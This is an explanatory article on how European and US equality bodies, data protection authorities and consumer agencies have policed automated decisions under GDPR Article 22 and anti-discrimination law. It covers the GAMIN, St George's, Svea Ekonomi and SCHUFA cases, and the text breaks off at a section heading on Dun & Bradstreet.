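# Equality Bodies and Data Protection Authorities as Early Regulators of Algorithms

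## The bodies, their powers and the laws they apply

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and consumer agencies are public institutions that enforce three older branches of law, and for several decades they did much of the policing of automated decisions. An equality body applies anti-discrimination law by helping victims, or by investigating or deciding cases. A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data and can inspect, order and fine. A consumer agency acts against businesses that mislead their customers or treat them unfairly. The best-known consumer agency, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dates from 1914, and the first equality bodies and data protection authorities date from the 1960s and 1970s. In *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe* (2025), a study for the Council of Europe, Xenidis writes that the overlap of discrimination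 law and data protection law has long been the main legal basis in Europe for dealing with algorithmic discrimination.

Each kind of body has a different legal basis for acting. If a bank uses a computer program to score loan applicants, the data protection authority has jurisdiction because the program uses applicants' personal data. The equality body has jurisdiction because lending is a service to the public and the program may put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. The consumer agency can act if the bank misled its customers about how it decides, or harmed them in a way they could not avoid. None of these bodies has to settle whether the program counts as "artificial intelligence", and a crude points table can discriminate just as a neural network can.

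### Personal data and Article 22

The main EU data protection statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. It puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Its best-known rule on algorithms, Article 22, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, whereas a film recommendation would not qualify.

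There are three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises the decision must contain "suitable measures", but Article 22 does not specify that these must include human review. This matters a lot for benefit offices and tax agencies, which usually act under a statute. The article also restricts decisions based on sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin, but sex and age do not count as sensitive data.

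Most disputes are about the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains it as processing without human intervention. In joint guidelines of 2018, the European authorities took the view that a token gesture, such as a clerk clicking "confirm" on every line, is not enough to escape the rule. The UK now has its own version of the rule, which uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". Under that provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came about through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

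Employers may not know whether their hiring decisions are fully automated, so they may be unable to tell a regulator whether Article 22 applies. *The use of algorithms for recruitment and selection* summarises a survey of 896 employers that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, commissioned in 2022. About 12% used algorithms to select candidates. In half of those cases, the employer did not know whether a person checked the automatic selection for people wrongly rejected.

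The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of simplifications known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the rewrite. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October that the governments had agreed a negotiating position. A final text also needs the European Parliament's agreement, and until then the 2016 wording stands.

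Two further duties in the GDPR are more useful to regulators than Article 22. The first is transparency. Under Articles 13 to 15, the controller must tell people that it makes automated decisions about them and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People can also request this information after a refusal.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk. One example is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is based on automated processing and leads to decisions with serious effects. The decisions need not be solely automated, so the duty applies even where an official signs each one. The controller must describe the system and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and planned safeguards.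 If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller has not reduced, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The authority then has eight weeks to respond, extendable by six, and can use any of its powers, including a ban.

On paper, that is close to a licence. But the controller assesses its own risk, and if it finds its safeguards adequate, it does not have to consult anyone.

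Data protection authorities are in a strong position on proof. Article 24 requires the controller to be able to show that it complies. Article 58 lets the authority demand any information it needs, conduct audits, and get access to all the personal data, premises and equipment. A rejected applicant has no such powers, and discrimination law had to deal with the problem of proof in another way.

### Unequal treatment and who must prove it

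EU discrimination law has separate tests for direct and indirect discrimination, which are worded almost identically from one directive to the next. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must turn into national law.) *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equality between men and women at work, defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse, because of their sex, than another person in a similar position is, has been or would be treated. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) applies the same two tests to racial or ethnic origin. The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is called disparate impact.

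Neither definition mentions intent, so both can cover decisions made by software. The important difference is in the defences they allow. An employer can justify indirect discrimination with good reasons. For direct discrimination in hiring, the main defence is to show that the job really requires a person of that sex or origin, as it might for an actor. The available defence therefore depends largely on whether a program uses the protected trait itself or a proxy, meaning data that stands in for the trait. A surname or postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin. The Dutch institute gives the example of work experience, since gaps in it can reflect maternity leave.

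EU discrimination law covers different fields depending on the ground of discrimination. The rules on racial and ethnic origin cover work, social security, healthcare, education, and goods and services including housing. The rules on sex cover work, social security, and goods and services. The rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment and training, so if a bank's algorithm refuses a 70-year-old a loan because of age, the applicant has to rely on national law. The race directive also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so the victim of a fraud model that uses citizenship as an input has to argue that citizenship is a proxy for ethnic origin.

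Victims of discrimination rarely hold the evidence. EU legislators addressed this for sex discrimination in a 1997 directive on the burden of proof, which they later merged into the 2006 directive, according to that directive's preamble on EUR-Lex. The complainant must now establish facts from which a court or other competent body may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was no breach. The preamble to the race directive states that these facts may include statistics where national rules allow it. The rule does not apply to criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court or body investigates the facts itself.

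*Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024), which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, gives equality bodies the job of finding those first facts. They must be able to open inquiries, on a complaint or on their own initiative, with "effective rights to access information and documents". Its preamble also cites a case that an equality body brought in its own name, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that discrimination can exist without an identified victim. This is useful in cases about algorithms because people often don't know that a program has filtered them out.

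### A worked example

Suppose an insurance company uses a program to screen applicants for claims-handling jobs. In one year, 500 men and 500 women apply. The program selects 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%) for interview and rejects everyone else, with no recruiter involved.

Anna, one of the rejected women, knows none of these figures. She knows that her refusal came late at night, eleven minutes after she applied, and that a former colleague with the same diploma got an interview. The only difference she can think of is the fourteen months she spent at home with a child. She can ask the company what logic the program follows and, since no human took part, demand that a person review her application. She would get her own data and perhaps a second chance, but not the pass rates, which concern other people. For those she needs the equality body, which opens an inquiry and obtains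 them.

The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats anything under 80% as a warning sign. The EU directives set no fixed threshold, so the national court or equality body decides whether the disadvantage is "particular". Sample size matters too. On a standard significance test, a program that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap this wide in about one in 100,000 hiring rounds of this size. With only 50 men and 50 women, the same percentages (15 passes against 9) would arise by chance roughly one time in six, and the company could reasonably argue that the gap was due to chance.

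With 1,000 applicants it does not, and the burden shifts. The company now opens up the program to show that sex is not an input. This turns out to be true. The program rejects everyone with a career break of more than six months in the past five years, which removes 50 men and 230 women. Of the people left it passes exactly one in three: 150 of 450 men and 90 of 270 women. Men and women with the same record fare the same, so the company has a good defence to a claim of direct discrimination. It has also just shown that its break rule causes the entire gap. (If part of Anna's absence was maternity leave, she has a shorter route, because the 2006 directive classes any less favourable treatment related to maternity leave as discrimination.)

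The company loses on the remaining issue, which is whether it can justify the break rule. Its aim of hiring people with up-to-date knowledge of insurance rules is unlikely to be disputed. Whether the break rule is an appropriate means depends on whether people with breaks do the job worse. In the company's records from the years before it bought the program, 82 of 100 recruits with a break passed probation (82%), compared with 336 of 400 without one (84%), a difference well within chance. There are no newer figures because the program has since rejected every applicant with a break. The rule is also unnecessary, because a half-hour test on current insurance rules, open to all applicants, would measure the knowledge the company wants.

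A similar rule with the same 30% and 18% could well survive if the law required recent hours of practice for the job, as it can for some medical work. But an employer cannot safely plead ignorance of its own software, because it cannot justify the program's rejection of women without knowing the reason for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights tells employers that they must be able to explain how an automated selection works fairly, and that they should get the explanation from the supplier if they bought the system.

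### Misled or harmed customers

Consumer agencies can act even when a case involves no personal data or protected group. The FTC's basic statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If a vendor advertises hiring software as free of bias without having tested it, the FTC can check that claim. EU countries have similar rules under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices.

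The agency's power is weaker when a company promises nothing about its algorithm, because deception is then much harder to establish and the agency has to prove injury.

### What each body can order

The bodies differ far more in what they can order than in what they can investigate. For equality bodies this is deliberate, because the 2024 directive lets each member state choose whether they issue non-binding opinions or binding decisions.

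| Body | What it can issue | If the other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | A ruling on whether someone broke equal treatment law | The ruling does not bind; the victim can go to court |
| Défenseur des droits (France) | Recommendations, and observations to a court | An injunction with a deadline, then a public report that names the offender |
| National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal (Finland) | A prohibition, with a conditional fine | The fine falls due |
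| Data protection authorities (EU) | Binding orders to change, stop or erase, and fines | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | A complaint, which often ends in a consent order that the company accepts | Court-imposed penalties for breaking the order |

An equality body can be active without binding powers. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also handles complaints about public services, children's rights, police conduct and whistleblowers. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) counts 60,353 attempted mediations among the files it closed that year, compared with 268 formal decisions, 120 of which were observations to courts. The institution can obtain information from administrations and private companies, and it can publish, which it describes as a power to know and a power to make known. In criminal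 discrimination cases it can also propose a settlement with a fine, which the public prosecutor must approve.

The Finnish tribunal's conditional fine costs a company nothing if it obeys, so it works only on conduct that is still going on. The FTC is similar in that it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice under its basic statute, only for breaching an order. Companies therefore have good reason to contest the wording of a consent order.

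Data protection authorities have the strongest powers, including fines in two tiers. Skipping an impact assessment exposes a company to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching Article 22 or the transparency duties, or defying an order, falls in the 4% tier. An order to stop processing can hurt more than a fine, because the company must switch the system off. Companies can challenge both fines and orders in court. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how far, its public authorities can be fined, so some may be exempt. They are still subject to orders.

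## Two early cases: French child health records and a London medical school, 1981–1988

In 1981 France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), refused to approve a computer system that selected small children for medical and social follow-up. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's equality body for race, found that a London medical school had discriminated through the program that screened its applicants. The French law behind the first case is the ancestor of Article 22 of the GDPR, although the CNIL stopped the system on other grounds.

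### GAMIN

A French law of July 1970 tied family allowances to compulsory medical examinations of small children. A doctor filled in a certificate when the child was eight days, nine months and two years old. One part went to the allowance office. The other, which recorded the medical findings and the parents' occupations and nationality, went to the local *département*'s mother-and-child health service.

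From 1973 the health ministry offered these services a program to process the certificates. Its name, GAMIN, stood for *Gestion automatisée de médecine infantile* and is also French for "kid". *Le système GAMIN* (Hoffsaes, 1982) describes how the program compared each certificate with a list of criteria and printed a "priority child" form for every child who met them. The form gave the reasons, which could be medical, the parents' occupation, or both. The health service then chose whether to send someone to the home, contact the family's doctor or do nothing, and reported its choice on a second form.

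Social workers in Paris and the neighbouring Val-de-Marne began refusing to return the forms in late 1974. They objected to the files and feared that labelling a child early in life could help bring about the predicted problem. In 1976 a trade union, the CFDT, published a pamphlet called *GAMIN... à risques !*, and the ministry responded by renaming the system. Some departmental councils, which paid the running costs, withdrew their funding. Many doctors seem to have resisted more quietly, by leaving out of the certificate anything that might hurt the child if disclosed.

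The dispute reached the CNIL under a January 1978 law on computing, files and liberties, which required public bodies to ask for the CNIL's opinion before creating a system that processed personal data. GAMIN predated the law, so the ministry only had to declare it, but in August 1980 it asked for a full opinion. This was a risk for the ministry, because the government could override an unfavourable opinion only by going through the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to the CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), the government had never yet done so.

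The CNIL's review took ten months. The CNIL held many working meetings with the ministry, including the division that had built GAMIN, and heard from trade unions and the professional bodies of doctors and midwives. It accepted the ministry's assurances on who would see the data and how the computer centres would protect it, but it also examined whether the model's logic suited its purpose.

The model scored children on about 170 medical and social risk factors. Article 2 of the 1978 law barred administrations and companies from relying solely on an automated profile for a decision that judged someone's behaviour. The CNIL accepted that a priority form could count as a profile. But it found no breach, because the form was only one of several aids for the doctor, who still decided what to do.

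On 16 June 1981 the CNIL gave an unfavourable opinion anyway. Its best argument was about the children the program did not select. A doctor who receives a form that wrongly flags a healthy child can correct it, but the computer prints no form for a child the program passes over. The CNIL warned that the doctor's later check might not correct the model's errors, and that too much trust in the method would lead services to neglect unselected children who needed help. It based this objection on Article 1 of the law, which requires computing to serve every citizen and forbids it to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

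The CNIL also objected to the criteria the program used. Doctors did not agree on them, and the national list of commonly accepted criteria was far shorter than the list of items on the certificates. Each *département* could have its own variant. Some criteria recorded facts and others a doctor's impression, and the program generated further criteria by combining them. The CNIL thought this mixture open to challenge under Article 3, which gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. It added that the 1970 law on the certificates did not expressly provide for processing them by computer.

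Some of the CNIL's reasoning is shaky. It argued that services might trust the forms too much, but also that teams sometimes decided without waiting for a form, because doctors filled in the certificates so unevenly and the computer took so long. It called the system's main function "either questionable, or useless or unused", but forms can't mislead staff who don't use them. The CNIL gave no figure for the children GAMIN had missed or wrongly flagged, and relied instead on the opinions of a lopsided selection of practitioners. According to Hoffsaes, it never met the doctors in the health services who liked GAMIN, because the ministry never asked them to come forward. The designers had dismissed their opponents as a noisy minority and expected to have to make only a few adjustments.

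Politics probably mattered too. The CNIL's members had long disagreed over whether to ban GAMIN or attach conditions to it, and they decided just after the left won power in France. Hoffsaes suggests they wanted to act before the new minister did. They had raised doubts about their independence by avoiding a direct clash with the interior ministry in an earlier opinion on identity cards, and the health ministry was an easier opponent.

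The CNIL allowed GAMIN to go on producing anonymous statistics, which could help to plan services and study the causes of disability, and gave the ministry one year, until June 1982, to end its other uses. It did not order the ministry to delete the files. In September 1981 the ministry announced that it would keep using the existing system until further notice, as the deadline allowed, while it worked on a replacement that the CNIL could accept. In May 1982 Hoffsaes described GAMIN as dead, but her article came out a month before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether all 34 *départements* stopped screening on time. By then the ministry had spent over 10 million francs on the system, which covered about 60% of the country's young children.

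### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, in London, received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of selection, hoping to save his colleagues work and make their choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains that he analysed how the staff chose and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

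That correlation measured only how closely the program copied the panel, so it was not the proof of quality it appeared to be. The panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and a program that copied it closely would do the same. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and the program used it in the score.

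Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw this happen in November 1986. In a blog post written more than thirty years later, he recalls noticing handwritten numbers on applicants' forms and sending the dean four letters asking how the school selected students. The one reply he received did not answer the question, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program. Then he happened to pass the open door of an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was processing applications.

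Collier asked Evans to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same candidate to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score became 37. Low scores were better, so the first version would get an interview and the second would not. Evans told Collier that race counted for much more than sex.

This was a very good test because all the other facts about the candidate stayed the same, so only the two changed entries could explain the 18 points. Nobody could have run it on the old panel, because a human selector asked to judge the same form twice remembers the first answer and has every reason to keep the second consistent.

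People at the school had overlooked or concealed the problem for years. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans raised concerns with his manager, who told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. According to Collier, Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when he walked in on the demonstration in 1986 and Collier told him the program was illegal.

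Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality the next day. (The Commission dated their report to December 1986.) The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Race Relations Act 1976 and concluded in findings published in February 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. The school had used surname and birthplace as proxies to fill in an explicit entry for race, and the program penalised that entry, so the school could not defend the program as a neutral rule that happened to have unequal effects.

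Up to 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their race or sex. About 70% of interviewed candidates received offers, and at the same rate around 40 of those 60 would have received one. Over the program's four years, up to about 240 applicants may have lost interviews.

The Commission could have served a non-discrimination notice, a formal order to stop that it could later back with a court injunction, but it decided not to. The school had cooperated fully, and *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that it scrapped the program and introduced new measures that satisfied the Commission. The school also tried to trace people who might have been harmed and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. This was a good result for future applicants but a poor one for earlier applicants, since three places is very little against a possible 240 interviews.

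The Commission's recommendations went beyond St George's. It held that all staff involved in a selection that uses a program are responsible for finding out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. It also asked for a question on racial origin on the national application form, because nobody could compare acceptance rates across racial groups without that information. The national admissions services for universities and polytechnics adopted this recommendation in 1990 and began to record the race of all home applicants.

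Getting rid of one program did not change how people at other schools treated applicants' surnames. In 1995 The Independent reported two surveys of medical school admissions. One found that white students were up to five times as likely to get a place as ethnic minority students with similar school grades. The other, from St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, found that they were about one and a half times as likely on average.

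### What each body could see

The CNIL knew about GAMIN because the ministry had to account for the system to it, in a file that set out the purposes, the data and the safeguards. The unions had also been attacking the system in public for years, so the CNIL knew where to look. In Britain, the Commission learned of the St George's program only because one lecturer walked past an open door, as no law required the school to disclose it to the Commission.

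Ranking the schools by intake would not have led an investigator to St George's either. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Shortly before the discovery, Collier and Burke had themselves published an article accusing several other London schools of biased selection. Younge explains that many of the applicants whom the program marked down at St George's got in later on their grades. Of the school's non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after exam results, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

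So the composition of the student body hid the bias at the first stage. To see it, the Commission needed either every applicant's scores or the program itself, and it got the program. That was enough, because the program was simple and Evans could change an entry on the screen and see the result.

The French method's weakness was that the CNIL could hold ten months of meetings and hearings for only a handful of systems. Between October 1980 and September 1981 it received 16,812 declarations of data processing and adopted about 90 opinions. Private companies only had to file a declaration, and the great majority of declarations stated that the system matched a standard model. The CNIL still believed that it had received only a small part of the required filings.

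### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

Article 2 of the 1978 law barred courts from basing a decision that judged human behaviour even partly on an automated profile. Administrations and private companies could use a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. French law still has a separate, stricter rule for courts, but the "sole" basis test for administrations and companies is the one that spread.

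Article 15 of the EU's first general data protection law, Directive 95/46/EC of 1995, turned the prohibition into a personal right. People could refuse to be subject to a decision that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as their creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or performance at work. Member states had to allow exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by statute, with safeguards. Article 12 gave people a right to learn the logic involved, similar to the right in Article 3 of the French law. Britain had no rule of this kind until it put the directive into national law in 1998, twelve years after Collier saw the screen at St George's.

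The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 kept the word "solely" and added explicit consent to the exceptions. The GDPR also introduced large fines, whereas the directive had left penalties to each country.

Throughout these changes the rule has depended on whether a human takes part in the decision. St George's would have been a much easier case than GAMIN on that test, because its computer rejected applications before any selector looked at them. GAMIN had a doctor at the end of the process, so the CNIL cleared it under Article 2 even though it thought the model unsound.

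The CNIL was able to stop GAMIN because it had the power to judge the whole system in advance, including whether the model was fit for its purpose. The GDPR keeps that power only as a duty of prior consultation, which depends on the controller's own view of the risk. The health ministry expected the CNIL to ask for a few adjustments at most, so under the GDPR it might well have decided that it did not need to consult anyone.

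## Credit scoring: from a Finnish tribunal to the EU's highest court, 2018–2026

The authorities that took on credit scoring mostly acted on complaints from individual customers who wanted to know why a lender had turned them down. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay, usually from how similar people have behaved. Two complaints about one lender, Svea Ekonomi, led to separate orders in Finland in 2018 and 2019. Two others, from Germany and Austria, reached the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds all national courts and authorities.

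### Svea Ekonomi and the Finnish tribunal

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials on credit from a Finnish online shop. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him, although he had no record of missed payments. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that when he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give a reason. It then explained that it had relied on a statistical score, and agreed that such a score could differ a lot from a person's real position and might seem unfair.

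He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, one of Finland's equality bodies. Finland's 2004 law on discrimination had stayed close to the EU minimum, which does not cover age or language in lending. Luckily for him, a broader act had come into force early in 2015, a few months before the refusal. According to a 2018 report by the Ombudsman, the new act covers almost all public and private activity and adds several grounds, including language and a catch-all for "other personal characteristics". The tribunal that heard the case put the man's place of residence under the catch-all.

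The ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to get a settlement, and in February 2017 asked the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal to rule. The man could have gone to the tribunal himself over his age, language or address, but Finnish law did not let individuals bring claims of sex discrimination there.

Svea's system worked in three steps:

1. It looked for missed payments in the company's own records and in the national credit data file. It found none for this applicant.
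2. It gave him points for his sex, age group, first language and place of residence. The points depended on how common bad credit records were in each group, according to population statistics.
3. It compared the total with a pass mark.

At no stage did the company ask about his income, debts or assets. Accounts differ on who produced the score. AlgorithmWatch attributes it to an outside supplier, while Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe it as the company's own. They also set out the tribunal's findings on each characteristic, which show what would have happened if one fact about the man had been different:

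| Characteristic | The applicant | With one change |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 31–40 | 51 or over: credit granted |
| Sex | Man | Woman: credit granted |
| First language | Finnish | Swedish: credit granted |
| Residence | Sparsely populated area (lowest points) | Population centre: more points |

According to the table, any one of three changes would have got him over the pass mark. If the system simply added up points, each change must have been worth at least as many points as he was missing. Being a man therefore lost him at least that many, and so did speaking Finnish. It also follows that the system would have given the same failing score to every Finnish-speaking man in his age group and area who had a clean record, regardless of income.

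Collier ran the same test at St George's when he had a clerk change one candidate's sex and race on the screen. Because the protected characteristics were inputs, the ombudsman did not need a thousand applicants and a significance test.

Accounts still differed on whether the score had decided the matter. When the case went to the tribunal, the ombudsman reported that Svea had said it based the refusal only on payment statistics for the man's area. The company's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that this was a misunderstanding, perhaps caused by poor communication with the customer. He said Svea always assessed each applicant individually and that the statistical forecast was only one part of the process. The tribunal looked at what the company had considered and found no individual assessment.

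### Does it matter if the statistics are right?

Finnish law gives a lender more room to defend itself than EU law does in cases of discrimination by sex or ethnic origin. Under the 2015 act, different treatment can be lawful if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. Svea relied on this defence, which had some basis because the law requires lenders to check creditworthiness.

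The statistics were probably right as far as they went. Men default more often than women in the data Svea used, and young men are over-represented in Finnish court judgments on consumer debt. But a real difference between groups can still be a poor reason to refuse an individual. If 8% of the men and 5% of the women in an age group have bad credit records, a lender that accepts all the women and refuses all the men turns away 92 reliable customers in every 100 men to avoid 8 unreliable ones, while accepting 5 unreliable customers in every 100 women.

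The weakest part of Svea's defence concerned the man's address. The system divided the country into a grid and gave his address the lowest score because his thinly populated square had produced no statistically significant information. So the company had no evidence that people in his area defaulted more, and an average score would have been the obvious choice.

The tribunal accepted that lending is a business and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but it rejected the means Svea used. In its view, the individual assessment required by law covers a person's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and a lender cannot instead base its decision solely on a model of how other people behave. The tribunal thought age might be a legitimate factor mainly for young applicants, which did not support Svea's case because the applicant was in his thirties. It also followed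 the EU position against using sex as an actuarial factor, which the Court of Justice had established in a 2011 insurance case.

Some of the tribunal's reasoning is too sweeping. All credit models use other people's behaviour to predict the applicant's. A salary of €3,000 a month predicts repayment only because earlier borrowers with that salary mostly repaid, so the line between "individual" and "statistical" evidence is less clear than the tribunal suggested. An address probably also carries some information about repayment in some cases, though according to AlgorithmWatch the tribunal seems to have thought it never does. A narrower and better argument is that Svea used the applicant's sex and first language, which don't bear directly on whether someone can pay, without trying to find out the applicant's income and debts, which do.

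Svea had a practical reason for this. The credit was tied to a single online purchase, and Sargeant and Magnusson note that this made detailed enquiries difficult or even impossible. A lender can't spend an hour checking someone's finances for such a small sale. But this argument would excuse any form of discrimination that saved the lender money, as long as the sale was small enough.

### What the tribunal ordered

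In decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018, the tribunal found multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on several grounds at once. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal classed this as direct discrimination. The tribunal prohibited Svea from continuing the practice, gave the company six months to comply and set a conditional fine of €100,000.

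The tribunal had no power to award compensation, so the man who had spent almost three years on the case received no money. Svea did not have to pay anything as long as it complied. Väre told MTV Uutiset that no outside body should define the company's lending criteria and that Svea would certainly appeal. It never did, and the decision became final.

The lack of an appeal was convenient for the ombudsman, but it also meant that no higher court tested the tribunal's reasoning. Väre had said that the case concerned the whole industry, because many lenders used similar systems. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, agreed. In a statement that Equinet published, she called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, but said that the practice was not exceptional and that she planned to examine other lenders. The prohibition bound only the company it named, so other lenders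 could ignore the warning until someone complained about them.

### The data protection ombudsman's order of 2019

A year later Finland's data protection authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, issued its own order against Svea. Press coverage has sometimes conflated the two cases, probably because both complainants were men who had wanted to buy building supplies. The applicant in the second case was 83, according to GDPR Register, a compliance software company. He had expected to pay by invoice, but Svea phoned the next day to say he did not qualify. When he asked for his data and an explanation, Svea refused, citing trade secrets.

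The first man would have got credit if he had been over 50, whereas the second was above a fixed upper age limit. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release on the European Data Protection Board's website, reports that the ombudsman rejected the use of a fixed limit in credit assessments because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The company itself said that its automatic processing had not considered the applicant's finances at all.

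The ombudsman also found that Svea's online service made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR, and that these fell under the exception for decisions needed to enter into a contract. Svea could therefore keep automating its decisions, but only with the safeguards and explanations that the GDPR requires. The ombudsman ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness, and to tell the complainant what logic the system used, how it had affected his application and what the consequences were. In a separate inquiry, opened without a complaint, the ombudsman found that Svea's notices to all applicants were too vague for them to understand why they had been refused.

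Svea had until 30 April 2019 to report its changes and did not appeal. The data protection ombudsman's order imposed no fine, but it went further than the tribunal's in one respect, because it required the company to explain its decisions to the customer as well as change its practices.

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, fined Svea Bank 45 million kronor (*Anmärkning och sanktionsavgift*, 2022), a little over €4 million and about forty times the Finnish conditional fine. It found that Svea Ekonomi, which had since merged into Svea Bank, had too little information about borrowers' finances when it approved loans of 80,000 to 400,000 kronor that customers had applied for between June and September 2019 (*Svea Bank receives a remark and an administrative fine*, 2022).

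These were different loans in a different country, so they don't show that Svea disobeyed the Finnish orders. But the same shortcut that excluded people in Finland who may well have been able to pay also exposed borrowers in Sweden to loans they might not have been able to afford.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Svea made its own lending decisions, so there was no doubt about who was responsible for them under Article 22. Responsibility is less clear when a lender buys a score from a credit information agency, a company that collects payment data and sells ratings of individuals. According to Advisense's *Legal Shift* (2023), the agencies maintained that even a score bad enough to rule out a loan, a tenancy or an electricity contract was not a decision, because the lender or landlord made the final decision. Several national legislatures had taken the same view, as in the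 preparatory papers for Sweden's act on credit information.

This left a gap in the law, because a rejected applicant could not learn from either the agency or the lender how the score had been calculated. The agency knew, but argued that it had made no decision and therefore did not have to explain the logic. The lender, which had made the decision, did not know how the agency had reached the score.

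The case that closed this gap concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. After receiving a negative rating from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to an applicant identified in court papers as OQ. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

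In its judgment of 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **A decision.** The Court gave this word a broad meaning, wide enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
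- **Solely automated processing.** SCHUFA's calculation was profiling by machine, and nobody disputed that.
- **Legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases in which the score was too low, so the score affected the applicant significantly.

The Court also pointed out that any other reading would let companies get around Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms.

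SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to the general ban. The contract exception was an awkward fit because the agency has no contract with the borrower. Germany had a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The weak point in the ruling is the phrase "draws strongly". The Court did not set a percentage, and an agency can always write to lenders that they should consider other factors as well. The lenders' own files would settle the point, because they record the score and the outcome for every applicant. A data protection authority could ask a bank for its refusal rate among applicants who score just below the cut-off. If the bank turns down 97 of every 100 of them, its written policy on human judgment doesn't much matter.

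The SCHUFA test is more demanding than the CNIL's approach to GAMIN, which required only that a doctor make the final choice. Under the test, the CNIL would have had to find out how often the health services followed the computer's form. Pending changes to Article 22 could alter the rule, but for now an agency can't escape it just by leaving the final decision to someone else.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what people can ask to know

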